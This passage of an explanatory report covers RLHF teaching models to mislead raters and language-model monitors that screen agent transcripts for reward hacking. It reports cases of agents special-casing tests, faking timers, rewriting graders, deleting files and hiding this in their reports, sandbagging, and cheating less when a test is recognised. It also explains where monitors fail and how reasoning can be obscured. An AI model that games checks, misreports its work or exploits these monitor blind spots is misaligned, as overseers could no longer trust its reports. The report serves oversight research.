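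Someone who watches a recording of the boat race can check the agent's behaviour independently, because its training did not depend on that person's opinion. The hand was trained to produce behaviour that its evaluators would accept, so their approval was not an independent check.

### How training exploits raters' mistakes

Developers now train language models in much the same way, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters judge a sample of answers, and a second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to predict their judgements. Developers then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

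Suppose that raters accept 90% of correct answers, 10% of answers with an obvious mistake and 40% of answers with a well-hidden one. These figures are invented, as are the numbers of each kind of answer:

| Out of 100 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 50 |
| Obvious mistake | 40 | 10 |
| Hidden mistake | 10 | 40 |
| Approved by raters | 45 + 4 + 4 = 53 | 45 + 1 + 16 = 62 |
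| Wrong but approved | 8 | 17 |

Approval rises by 9 percentage points although the model is no better at the task. The raters are as careful as before, but they now face harder cases, so their error rate rises from 13% to 22%, counting the five correct answers they reject each time.

Training could even make the answers worse. If a change of style hid the ten remaining obvious mistakes and added five new hidden ones, only 45 answers would be correct, yet approval would rise slightly to 62.5%.

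Reviewers still approve correct answers most often. Correcting an obvious mistake raises an answer's chance of approval by 80 percentage points, while hiding the mistake raises it by only 30. Training therefore favours learning the task if the model can, and favours hiding mistakes mainly when the task is too hard for it.

### Testing raters before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect with real people. They used two tasks for which they could determine the correct answer independently:

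- **Question answering.** The model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and argued for its choice. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Three to five people working without a time limit had established the correct answers.
- **Programming.** The model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem, 34 on average.

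The researchers trained question-answering models with two rewards, one task-specific and one general. The task-specific reward model imitated people's judgements of arguments about the passages. The general one learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

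For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, through the freelance website Upwork to judge the answers. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Raters had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and they could run programs on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

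| | Question answering, task-specific reward | Question answering, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in raters' approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, raters did worse than chance.

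The trained question-answering models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and their arguments contradicted themselves less often. The trained programming model wrote denser code with fewer of the mistakes that raters usually looked for first. Raters found this code hard to follow, so they relied on their own tests. In one case, a program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%, but it was clear enough for a rater to find its error.

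As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models with a reward for actual correctness. Correctness improved, and these models misled raters much less. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards caused the misleading behaviour, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### Time limits, raters and faults in the experiment

Raters had three minutes to check a 5,000-token passage that most people would need about fifteen minutes to read. The short limit probably explains why they made so many mistakes even before RLHF, but it cannot by itself explain the increase afterwards, because the limit stayed the same. A longer limit might still have reduced the increase, since someone who has read the whole passage is harder to fool with an invented quotation. The researchers did not vary the limit, so they could not measure this.

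Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the raters' higher error rates. Raters used the full three minutes for answers from both versions of the model. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (an average of 558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The researchers had dropped careless or inaccurate raters after a trial, keeping 35 of 45 for question answering and 10 of 20 for programming. Error rates rose for nine of the ten programming raters, so a few gullible people did not cause the result. Professional programmers might have done better, but the study did not include raters of different ability.

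A more serious objection concerns how the researchers trained the models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only the beginning of each passage during RLHF. In 86–88% of cases, that excerpt did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the passage at all. The model could therefore learn almost nothing except how to persuade, because it lacked the information to learn to answer correctly and the reward did not depend on whether its answers were correct.

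Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward and full passages, using a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, although accuracy then stayed close to chance. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result.

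They did not repeat the experiment with raters, and they accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. Wen and colleagues told them that the information was limited on purpose, because real raters often lack information too. Even so, the question-answering figures probably exaggerate what happens when developers give the model and the reward enough information.

The programming result is somewhat more secure because the reward came from running the programs, and its correlation with raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). However, the training code cut short about 35% of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code.

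Chandna and colleagues also found that, in their reproduction of the original training, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, for about 98% of questions. No rater could have seen this from a single argument, which might look reasonable on its own, but counting the answers revealed that the model was not choosing between them.

### Later evidence

Other studies found that approval can rise while honesty falls. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

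Raters may also reward agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively.

Making the judge more sceptical may not reduce fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), the models' training reward depended only on how far they changed a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, fabricated claims on one set of tests rose from about one per conversation to more than six after 100 training steps. The models used false information in nearly every case, compared with 73% for a neutral listener. A possible explanation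 is that a stubborn listener demands more evidence but cannot check it. The listener was a program, so people might respond differently.

### More time and better tools

Giving raters more time is the most obvious remedy, but it is expensive. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI asked contractors to find the problems in short programs. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and took about 50 minutes per program. At that rate, the 900 judgements for the backflip would have taken 750 hours instead of one. The contractors still missed many bugs, sometimes because they did not know the software library involved.

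Having several raters judge each answer and vote removes some individual mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes 80.6%. Voting helps less when the same answer fools everyone, as the robot hand did.

Tools can give raters information they would otherwise lack. Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the raters. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, however, it was right only 60.5% of the time. The researchers tested different parts of its output on these difficult sentences, with separate groups of raters:

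| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct |
| The above, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than with no assistance |

Raters did best overall when they saw only search results and quotations. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped more when the fact-checker was right, but raters also followed it when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters who receive a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant.

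The best overall system used the fact-checker's verdict when the fact-checker was confident, and otherwise used a vote of raters with quotations. It was right 91.3% of the time. But the researchers chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the system might do slightly worse on new ones.

The benefit for raters also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unassisted raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. On the difficult sentences, quotations no longer helped significantly, and seeing everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, made people less accurate. A team that uses such a tool needs to keep testing whether it helps.

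### Model-written critiques

A language model can also help raters by pointing out possible flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this with summaries of short texts. Raters found about 50% more flaws when they could see a model's critiques. In summaries that people had written to mislead, raters with critiques also found the intended flaws 50% more often. The second result matters more here, since ordinary mistakes are easier to notice than mistakes that training has selected because raters miss them.

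McAleese and colleagues applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT. To train it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, described them, and then rated critiques partly by whether they mentioned the bugs. The planted bugs were important because a critic trained only to please raters could learn to write convincing complaints about correct code, and so mislead reviewers just as the model it was checking might.

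CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than the contractors did, and contractors who used it wrote more thorough reviews than those who worked alone. It also reported bugs that did not exist, and contractors removed only some of these. Reviews written with CriticGPT therefore had fewer false or trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own, but more than reviews by contractors alone.

The researchers also ran CriticGPT, without the search step that normally makes its critiques more thorough, on training answers that a rater had called "flawless". Most of these answers were not about code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers to a similar degree. This is not a fair comparison, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT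 had flagged. In about three-quarters of the flagged cases, the second rater did not agree that CriticGPT had found a serious problem.

Critiques have other limits. The programs in the study were short, whereas a coding agent may change many files at once. Saunders and colleagues found that models may fail to describe flaws they can detect, so a critic reporting no flaws is weak evidence that an answer is good. Neither study trained a new model on the improved ratings. McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs would lead to better models, but point out that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own, which a model could then learn to exploit during training.

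### Reviewers whose judgements never enter training

Developers can also keep a separate group of reviewers, here called auditors, and never use their judgements as a reward. Training then cannot adapt directly to the auditors' habits. In the invented example, 8 of the 53 approved answers were wrong before training (15%), compared with 17 of 62 afterwards (27%). Auditors who reliably recognised hidden mistakes could detect this increase by checking a sample of approved answers from each stage. They would expect to find about 15 and 27 errors in samples of 100, but only about 3 and 5 in samples of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

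Keeping reviewers' verdicts out of training does not by itself stop a model from misleading the reviewers. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, training used none of the raters' verdicts, but the trained models still misled the raters because the rewards had the same weaknesses as they did. Similarly, a new evaluator watching the robot hand through the original camera would have made the same mistake as the first.

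Auditors therefore need better evidence than the training raters had, such as footage from a second camera, the whole passage or a full set of tests. Each judgement then takes more work, but auditors need to check only a sample, while training may require thousands of ratings.

Replacing the auditors with an automated detector does not necessarily solve the problem. Wen and colleagues tested a method that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on programs from Wen and colleagues' own RLHF model.

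The separation can also break down gradually. Suppose a team trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that the auditors like best. The team has selected for mistakes that the auditors miss, even though no audit result served as a reward. Repeatedly adjusting the reward until the auditors approve has the same effect. A team can limit this by using audits mainly to find what the training raters cannot see, and by bringing in new auditors with different evidence for the final check.

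## Reading the records of language-model agents at scale

A language-model agent's transcript often contains evidence that its final answer leaves out. A user checking one small task might read the whole transcript, but a company can produce many thousands of transcripts, some as long as several novels. Reviewers therefore have to choose which ones to read, usually with another model's help.

### Where a reward hack appears in a transcript

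Suppose a company asks a coding agent for a function that gives the day of the week for any date, and supplies three tests. The following transcript is invented:

| Part of the transcript | What it contains | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The task and its rules | Write a function that works for any date and passes the three tests |
| Reasoning | Text the model writes before it acts | Leap years are complicated, and the tests use only three dates |
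| Commands and edits | What the agent does | Adds the correct answers for those three dates and returns "Monday" for every other date |
| Outputs | The results of the commands | Three tests passed |
| Final report | What the agent tells the user | The function works for any date |

Someone who reads only the instructions, the test results and the final report would approve this work. The edit shows that the agent *special-cased* the tests, meaning that it wrote code to recognise them instead of solving the problem. A reviewer could confirm this by trying other dates, since the function would be right for only about one in seven. The agent's reasoning suggests that it did this knowingly, but the edit would be a reward hack even without that reasoning.

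Some agents disclose their special-casing. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI agents, published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts. In one, the agent stored finished solutions to two known programming problems in its code and listed this as a feature of the final version.

Other agents leave the hack out of their report. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to update a set of tests. In its reasoning, the agent mentions removing a failing test, but in its final report it puts a tick next to "Integration Tests Converted". A reviewer can catch this more reliably by comparing the report with the edits than by asking the agent. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated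 and most would not admit it when asked.

### Scoring every transcript and reading a few

METR uses a language model as a *monitor* to pick out suspicious transcripts. The process has three steps:

1. Divide the transcript into chunks, and repeat its first five messages in every chunk so that the monitor knows what the task was.
2. Have the monitor give a score from 0 to 10 for the suspected behaviour, with a reason.
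3. Choose a threshold, and have people read the transcripts that score above it.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026), a test of very long programming tasks, gave 1,300 runs a suspicion score between 0 and 1. A score near 0 means honest work. A score of about 0.3 means the agent has taken a first step towards an exploit, such as reading a solution file, and 0.85 or more means the submitted work deliberately bypasses the checks. Reviewers can use a scale like this to examine successful exploits before abandoned attempts.

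Lowering the threshold at which a monitor flags a transcript catches more reward hacks but also flags more honest work. METR estimated that its staff could handle a *false-positive rate* of about 5% during an evaluation, meaning that the monitor flags 5% of clean transcripts. At that rate, its best monitors caught 87% of reward hacks and 78% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

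Some of the hacks they missed were obvious. One agent, assigned to make a program run faster, replaced the computer's clock with one that ran a thousand times too slowly, so that the scoring program would record a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the code described this as a "performance trick". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with timers.

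Monitors also tended to give scores at the ends of the scale. This makes the threshold hard to adjust, because moving it from 4 to 6 changes little if almost every transcript scores 0 or 10.

The 87% may overstate how well monitors would do on new transcripts. METR found its examples of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using a model to classify runs. People then checked each example. Hacks that all three methods missed could not be labelled as hacks, so the test probably contains too few subtle ones. The test also had only 103 examples of agents bypassing or ignoring a task's rules without being told to.

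### Most flags can be false alarms

Newer monitors catch more misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's test with several models, including GPT-6 Astra. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacks and around 80% of the sandbagging.

However, the number of false alarms depends mostly on how many clean transcripts there are. Suppose a monitor catches 98% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of clean transcripts, and a company runs it on 10,000 transcripts:

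| | If 1% contain a hack | If 0.1% contain a hack |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts with a hack | 100 | 10 |
| Hacks the monitor flags | 98 | About 10 |
| Clean transcripts it flags | 495 | About 500 |
| Precision (share of flags that are real) | 17% | 2% |
| Transcripts read for each hack found | 6 | 52 |

The monitor is equally good in both cases, but if reading a transcript takes 15 minutes, the reviewers spend about an hour and a half on each hack they find in the first case and 13 hours in the second.

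The general formula for precision is

precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)),

where r is the monitor's recall, f is its false-positive rate and p is the share of transcripts that contain a hack. For half the flags to be real, f has to fall to about 1% when p is 1%, and to about 0.1% when p is 0.1%. Even demonstrating such a low rate takes a lot of data. A monitor would have to clear about 3,000 known clean transcripts without a single false alarm before a tester could put the 95% upper bound at 0.1%. MALT has 1,014 clean transcripts that people have checked.

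The dataset has another 8,229 transcripts that METR presumes are clean, but METR estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. A perfect monitor tested on these transcripts would appear to have a false-positive rate of about 6%, because it would correctly flag the mislabelled ones. METR avoided this problem by measuring its monitors only on transcripts that people had checked.

Flagging still cuts reading by a factor of about 17 if 1% of transcripts contain a hack. A reviewer who picked transcripts at random would read 100 for each hack, compared with six from the monitor's list. This factor can never exceed r/f, which is about 20 for this monitor, however rare hacks are.

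Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but unsuitable when a team has to catch nearly every case. The first of these uses needs some care too. If a monitor flags a share q of all transcripts, the estimated share of hacks is

p = (q − f) / (r − f).

In the 1% example, the monitor flags 5.93% of the transcripts, and the formula correctly gives (0.0593 − 0.05) / (0.98 − 0.05) = 0.01. If the false-positive rate on the company's own transcripts is 5.5% but the team still assumes 5%, the estimate rises to 1.5%. With the same wrong assumption and a true share of 0.1%, the estimate is about 0.6%, about six times the true share. A team can avoid this error by reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts and counting the real hacks.

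To measure how often a monitor misses misbehaviour and how often it raises false alarms, a team needs transcripts for which it already knows whether misbehaviour occurred. It can create some of these itself. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a detector for answers that an agent obtains without doing the work. The researchers tested it by inserting the correct answer into runs that the detector had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing supported the answer and 2 of the 45 in which the agent's code had produced it.

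After 50 false alarms in a row, a reviewer may also expect the next flagged transcript to be clean, and a false statement by the agent can reinforce that expectation. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), the researcher peralice describes skimming Claude Fable 5.2 runs that a grader had marked as cheating. The grader seemed to be wrong, judging by what the model had written. When peralice looked more closely, it turned out that the model had misreported numbers in its own code, and that the difference mattered to what its solution did.

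A model trained to find misbehaviour can learn to exploit its own reward. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) first rewarded AI auditors for how concerning their findings were, or for correctly identifying a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations worked better, but the auditors also had to train on harmless models to keep false alarms low.

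### How often current models cheat

Reports from late 2026 suggest that reward hacking is becoming rarer in some of the newest models. In December, the AI security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8% of its runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

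The 0.1% column may therefore become more relevant than the 1% column for a company using the best of these models. A monitor that was good enough for an older model could produce almost nothing but false alarms for a newer one. The company would face fewer hacks but need a more precise monitor to find them efficiently.

But these rates vary greatly between tests. Claude Opus 5.5 hacked the reward in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The model took shortcuts in 11.2% of cases in CheatBench, and cheated in about 30% of runs on an unfinished benchmark that peralice helped to build. All three tests deliberately offer opportunities to cheat, so they don't measure how often the model cheats in ordinary work.

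Other recent results differ just as widely:

- Across 97 tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, two Claude models reached answers without doing the work in about one run in eight, and a GPT model did so in half. People checked all 63 cases the detector reported for one of the Claude models and the GPT model, and every one was real. High precision is easier to achieve when hacks are this common.
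- In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents tasks that require several steps and tools, rates for 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate.
- Zhang examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of overselling success, such as claiming that unfinished work was complete, and about 2% contained a severe case of evading review or monitoring. These categories are not the same as reward hacking, but they come from ordinary use.

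A model may also cheat less because it recognises a test. When peralice added a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice describes the findings as tentative. If the effect is general, low cheating rates in tests could partly result from the model recognising that it is being tested, and a company would need to read transcripts from real use to find out how often the model cheats there.

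### TRACE: hacks written to be hard to find

Three research projects from 2026 show which hacks monitors are likely to miss. The projects decided what counts as a hack in different ways, which affects how informative their scores are.

*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) introduces TRACE, a collection of coding-session transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5. Some contain a reward hack from a list of 54 kinds, and others contain none. The model was told to make the hacks subtle and to develop them gradually. Three software engineers independently judged whether each transcript was realistic and whether it contained a hack. They accepted about 81%, which left 268 transcripts with hacks and 249 without.

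The engineers' agreement on whether a hack existed had a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.776. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people each label half the transcripts as hacks, they would agree on 50% by chance, so a kappa of 0.776 means they agree on about 89%.

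The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several at once. The second figure is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the hacked and clean transcripts, although Deshpande and colleagues describe it as the share of hacks detected. Random guessing would score about 50% on a set split evenly between hacked and clean transcripts.

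Some of the low scores reflect caution about flagging transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms when it judged transcripts one at a time, but it found very few of the hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it judged ten together, presumably because an odd way of passing a test stands out next to ordinary ones. Models also did better when most transcripts in a group were clean, as they would be in most real collections.

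Models were fairly good at identifying hacks that change or target tests, which leave recognisable traces in the code. They did much worse with hacks that depend on understanding what the user wanted, such as exploiting leaked information or padding code with comments to make it look better. Deshpande and colleagues found three common mistakes in the monitors' reasoning:

- The user in the transcript accepted the result, so the monitor did too.
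- The agent openly described what it was doing, and the monitor took this as evidence of honesty.
- The monitor treated a deliberate shortcut as ordinary bad engineering.

Human reviewers could easily make the same mistakes, although Deshpande and colleagues report that people did well on both kinds of hack. Their study may overstate how well people detect hacks, because the final collection left out transcripts that the engineers had rejected. A hack too subtle for the engineers to notice would probably not be in it.

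Having a second model review the transcripts may not help much. The three best models agreed with one another on 90.9% of transcripts, about as often as a single model gave the same answer when run again (90.1%). Since these models missed many hacks, they probably missed many of the same ones.

### BAITBENCH: hacks that a hidden test exposes

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) used a more objective sign of reward hacking. Agents built programs that make predictions from tables of data, and tried to maximise their score on a public test. Each task contained a shortcut that would raise the score on this test but not on a hidden one.

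In one task, each row of data belongs to a person, device or other entity, and the value to predict is

y = βᵀx + b_e + noise.

The first term depends on the row's measurements, x, and a program can legitimately learn it. The second, b_e, is a constant for each entity, unrelated to the measurements. The same entities appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up an entity's earlier values instead of predicting new ones. The hidden test contains new entities, so the lookup fails there.

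Two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, judged each run from its code, its log and its scores on both tests. They agreed on 93.6% of runs (κ = 0.872) and labelled the run as reward hacking in 57.1% of their verdicts. A third model, from another company, put the rate at 59.5%. The researchers also validated the judges against human annotations.

In the tasks that measured prediction error, the typical gap between the public and hidden scores was 1.005 for runs the judges called hacks and 0.012 for the others. Prasad and colleagues point out that this does not independently confirm the verdicts, because the judges had seen the hidden scores. For the same reason, the high agreement does not show how well a reviewer would do with only a transcript. Reviewers in ordinary work may have no hidden test to consult.

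The two judges agreed much less on a task with random labels, where no program could beat 50% except by luck or cheating. One judge found reward hacking in 11.7% of these runs and the other in 21.0% (κ = 0.52). Agents often broke the rules by looking at the test answers while comparing possible solutions. The judges' instructions counted this as reward hacking only if it affected the final submission, which is harder to determine than whether a program contains a lookup table. A team that cares about rule-breaking itself would need to give its monitor a stricter definition.

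### RH-Detect: monitors on several collections

The definition also matters when comparing monitors. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public collections into one format and kept each collection's original labels. Some labels came from human reviewers, others from a model or a fixed rule. They tested six models on 5,021 examples from six of the collections, including TRACE and MALT.

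The best model had a 96.2% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hack higher than a randomly chosen clean example. At the standard threshold, it was right 93.1% of the time and flagged 3.5% of the clean examples. The weakest model, GPT-5 Nano, flagged 35.3% of them.

The four strongest models that completed all the tests were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on TRACE and MALT than on the rest of the examples, a gap that is not visible in these averages. Their recall fell by 24.7 to 28.4 points, so the main problem was missed hacks. This weakness matters for reviewing agents because TRACE and MALT contain long transcripts in which the agent uses tools, while most of the other examples are shorter.

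These four models were right on at least 98% of the hacks in which an agent changed the code that calculates its reward, but on only 54% to 72% of those in which it interfered with the surrounding system, for instance by changing a time limit. However, there were at most 43 examples of the second type.

Quan and colleagues note that the collections differ in many ways, including label quality, so length and tool use may not explain the whole gap. They also excluded transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. Hall and Thompson describe an investigation with much longer transcripts. METR investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation involved about 1,300 transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI analysis and warned that its AI analysts may have made errors that nobody caught.

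### Search, clusters and excerpts

A single suspicion score is only one way to find transcripts worth reading. The methods differ mainly in what reviewers have to know beforehand:

| Method | What reviewers need to know | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | Words that tend to accompany the hack | Hacks that the agent describes in other words |
| Check for edited files | Which files the agent should not change | Special-casing, which leaves the tests untouched |
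| Search by a model | A description of the behaviour | Behaviour that nobody thought to describe |
| Clustering | Nothing specific | Rare hacks that end up in a large, ordinary group |

*EvilGenie* compared three ways of detecting misbehaviour, which were checking for edited test files, having a model judge the agent's work, and running extra tests that the agent could not see. The model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly. File checks remain useful because they take little computation and do not depend on a model's classification.

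Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, helps people analyse large collections of transcripts. For the study of real coding sessions, Zhang and the Docent team wrote detailed descriptions of the two behaviours they wanted to find, and a model checked every session against them. The results link to the full transcripts, so readers can judge whether a reported case is real.

Clustering can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to describe. Rosu and Wang used it to find out what their AI auditors had learned. A small model summarised each of 81,000 transcripts in a paragraph, and a program grouped similar summaries and named the groups according to how they differed. This produced 14 kinds of strategy. A reviewer can read 14 descriptions in a few minutes, then open some transcripts from any group that looks odd. Comparing the groups' sizes at different checkpoints could also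 show when a shortcut began to spread.

Clustering can find only what the summaries include, just as the captions limited the written summaries of game-playing agents. If a summary describes the coding agent in the first example only as having written a date function and passed its tests, clustering will group the transcript with honest ones.

Excerpts carry a similar risk. Quan and colleagues had a model quote the most suspicious passages from each transcript, then judged the transcript from those quotations alone. On 800 examples, Qwen 3.5 Flash ranked a hack above a clean example 97.7% of the time with whole transcripts and 95.8% with its own excerpts. With excerpts chosen by the weaker GPT-5 Nano, the figure was 87.9%. The experiment had no human readers, but people could also miss a hack if the excerpts leave out the important command.

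People still have to read some transcripts themselves, as Anthropic's human auditor did to find two of the three saboteurs. Reviewers can also set aside time to read randomly chosen transcripts, which may contain hacks that no search was designed to find.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

A model's reasoning can make a reward hack easy to recognise. Hall and Thompson describe a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for solving programming problems. It found that it shared some code with the program that graded it, and changed that code to accept every answer. It wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would "believe every submission is correct". Every AI auditor agreed with the human reviewers that this was reward hacking.

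In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI found that a weaker model could read a more capable model's reasoning and catch it reward hacking (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). But when they penalised the more capable model in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, it could learn to hide the intention and continue cheating. Using reviewers' approval as a reward creates the same problem. The reasoning is more useful as evidence if training does not reward the model for making it look innocent.

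Later results suggest that seeing an agent's reasoning matters less when the hack is visible in its actions. METR found that hiding the reasoning from its monitors made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, although few of the hacks came with reasoning to hide. Hiding the reasoning did make sandbagging harder to detect. A deliberately poor attempt can look just like an honest one, whereas a reward hack usually leaves evidence in the code. When METR had a model rewrite the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer or multilingual, the monitors did about as well as before.

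Quan and colleagues found that the effect depends on the monitor:

| What the monitor read | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole transcript | 97.7% | 81.6% | 77.9% |
| Everything except the reasoning | 95.0% | 81.6% | 84.9% |
| Only the reasoning | 64.5% | 58.8% | 65.5% |

The figures are again the chance that a model ranks a hack above a clean example, and guessing would give 50%. The small model in the last column was tested on a larger set than the other two, so only comparisons within a column are fair. All three did badly when given only the reasoning, perhaps partly because some transcripts contain little of it. The small model did better without the reasoning, perhaps because the extra text obscured the evidence of a hack or made the hack look legitimate.

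Stronger models can also be persuaded. Hall and Thompson report that during the Hugging Face investigation, METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted an agent's view of events without questioning it. A person might do the same after reading several pages of plausible justification. One precaution is to read the instructions and the edits first, decide whether the work meets the request, and only then read the agent's reasoning. This is similar to writing down what you expect before watching a game-playing agent. These studies did not test the precaution with people.

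Agents that mention a shortcut in their reasoning do not always describe it as wrong. Prasad and colleagues found that, in BAITBENCH runs that both judges called hacks, six of the seven agents usually showed some awareness of the shortcut. But DeepSeek V4 Pro presented it as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its hacks and explicitly questioned its validity in only 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7%. Reviewers searching the reasoning for admissions of cheating would therefore miss most of these hacks, but could find many of them by searching for descriptions of the shortcut.

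Brodsky (2026) reports in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* that such reasoning is a greater problem when an agent's actions are ambiguous, because the reasoning may then be the main clue that something has gone wrong. All these methods also need records and checks that the agent cannot alter. For this reason, Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that the systems that record and display agents' work should be protected as critical to security.

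## Supervising an agent while it works

Someone who supervises an agent as it works can stop a harmful action, such as deleting a file, before it takes effect. Reading the transcript afterwards would show the deletion but not undo it. To intervene in time, the supervisor has to keep up with the agent and be paying attention at the right moment, possibly after hours in which nothing went wrong.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers several jobs. As *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out, a person may approve a plan, confirm a payment, watch a stream of actions or inspect the result, and each job gives them different information. Someone who approves a plan cannot catch a wrong value in a command that later carries it out.

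### Blocking actions during training

An agent usually learns to avoid a harmful action only after trying it or something similar, which makes training a risky time. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether a person could prevent every such mistake in three Atari games. Their method has five steps:

1. The game runs slowly enough for a person to see each situation and the action the agent proposes.
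2. If the action would be catastrophic, the person replaces it with a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward.
3. The program records each situation and proposed action, and whether the person blocked it.
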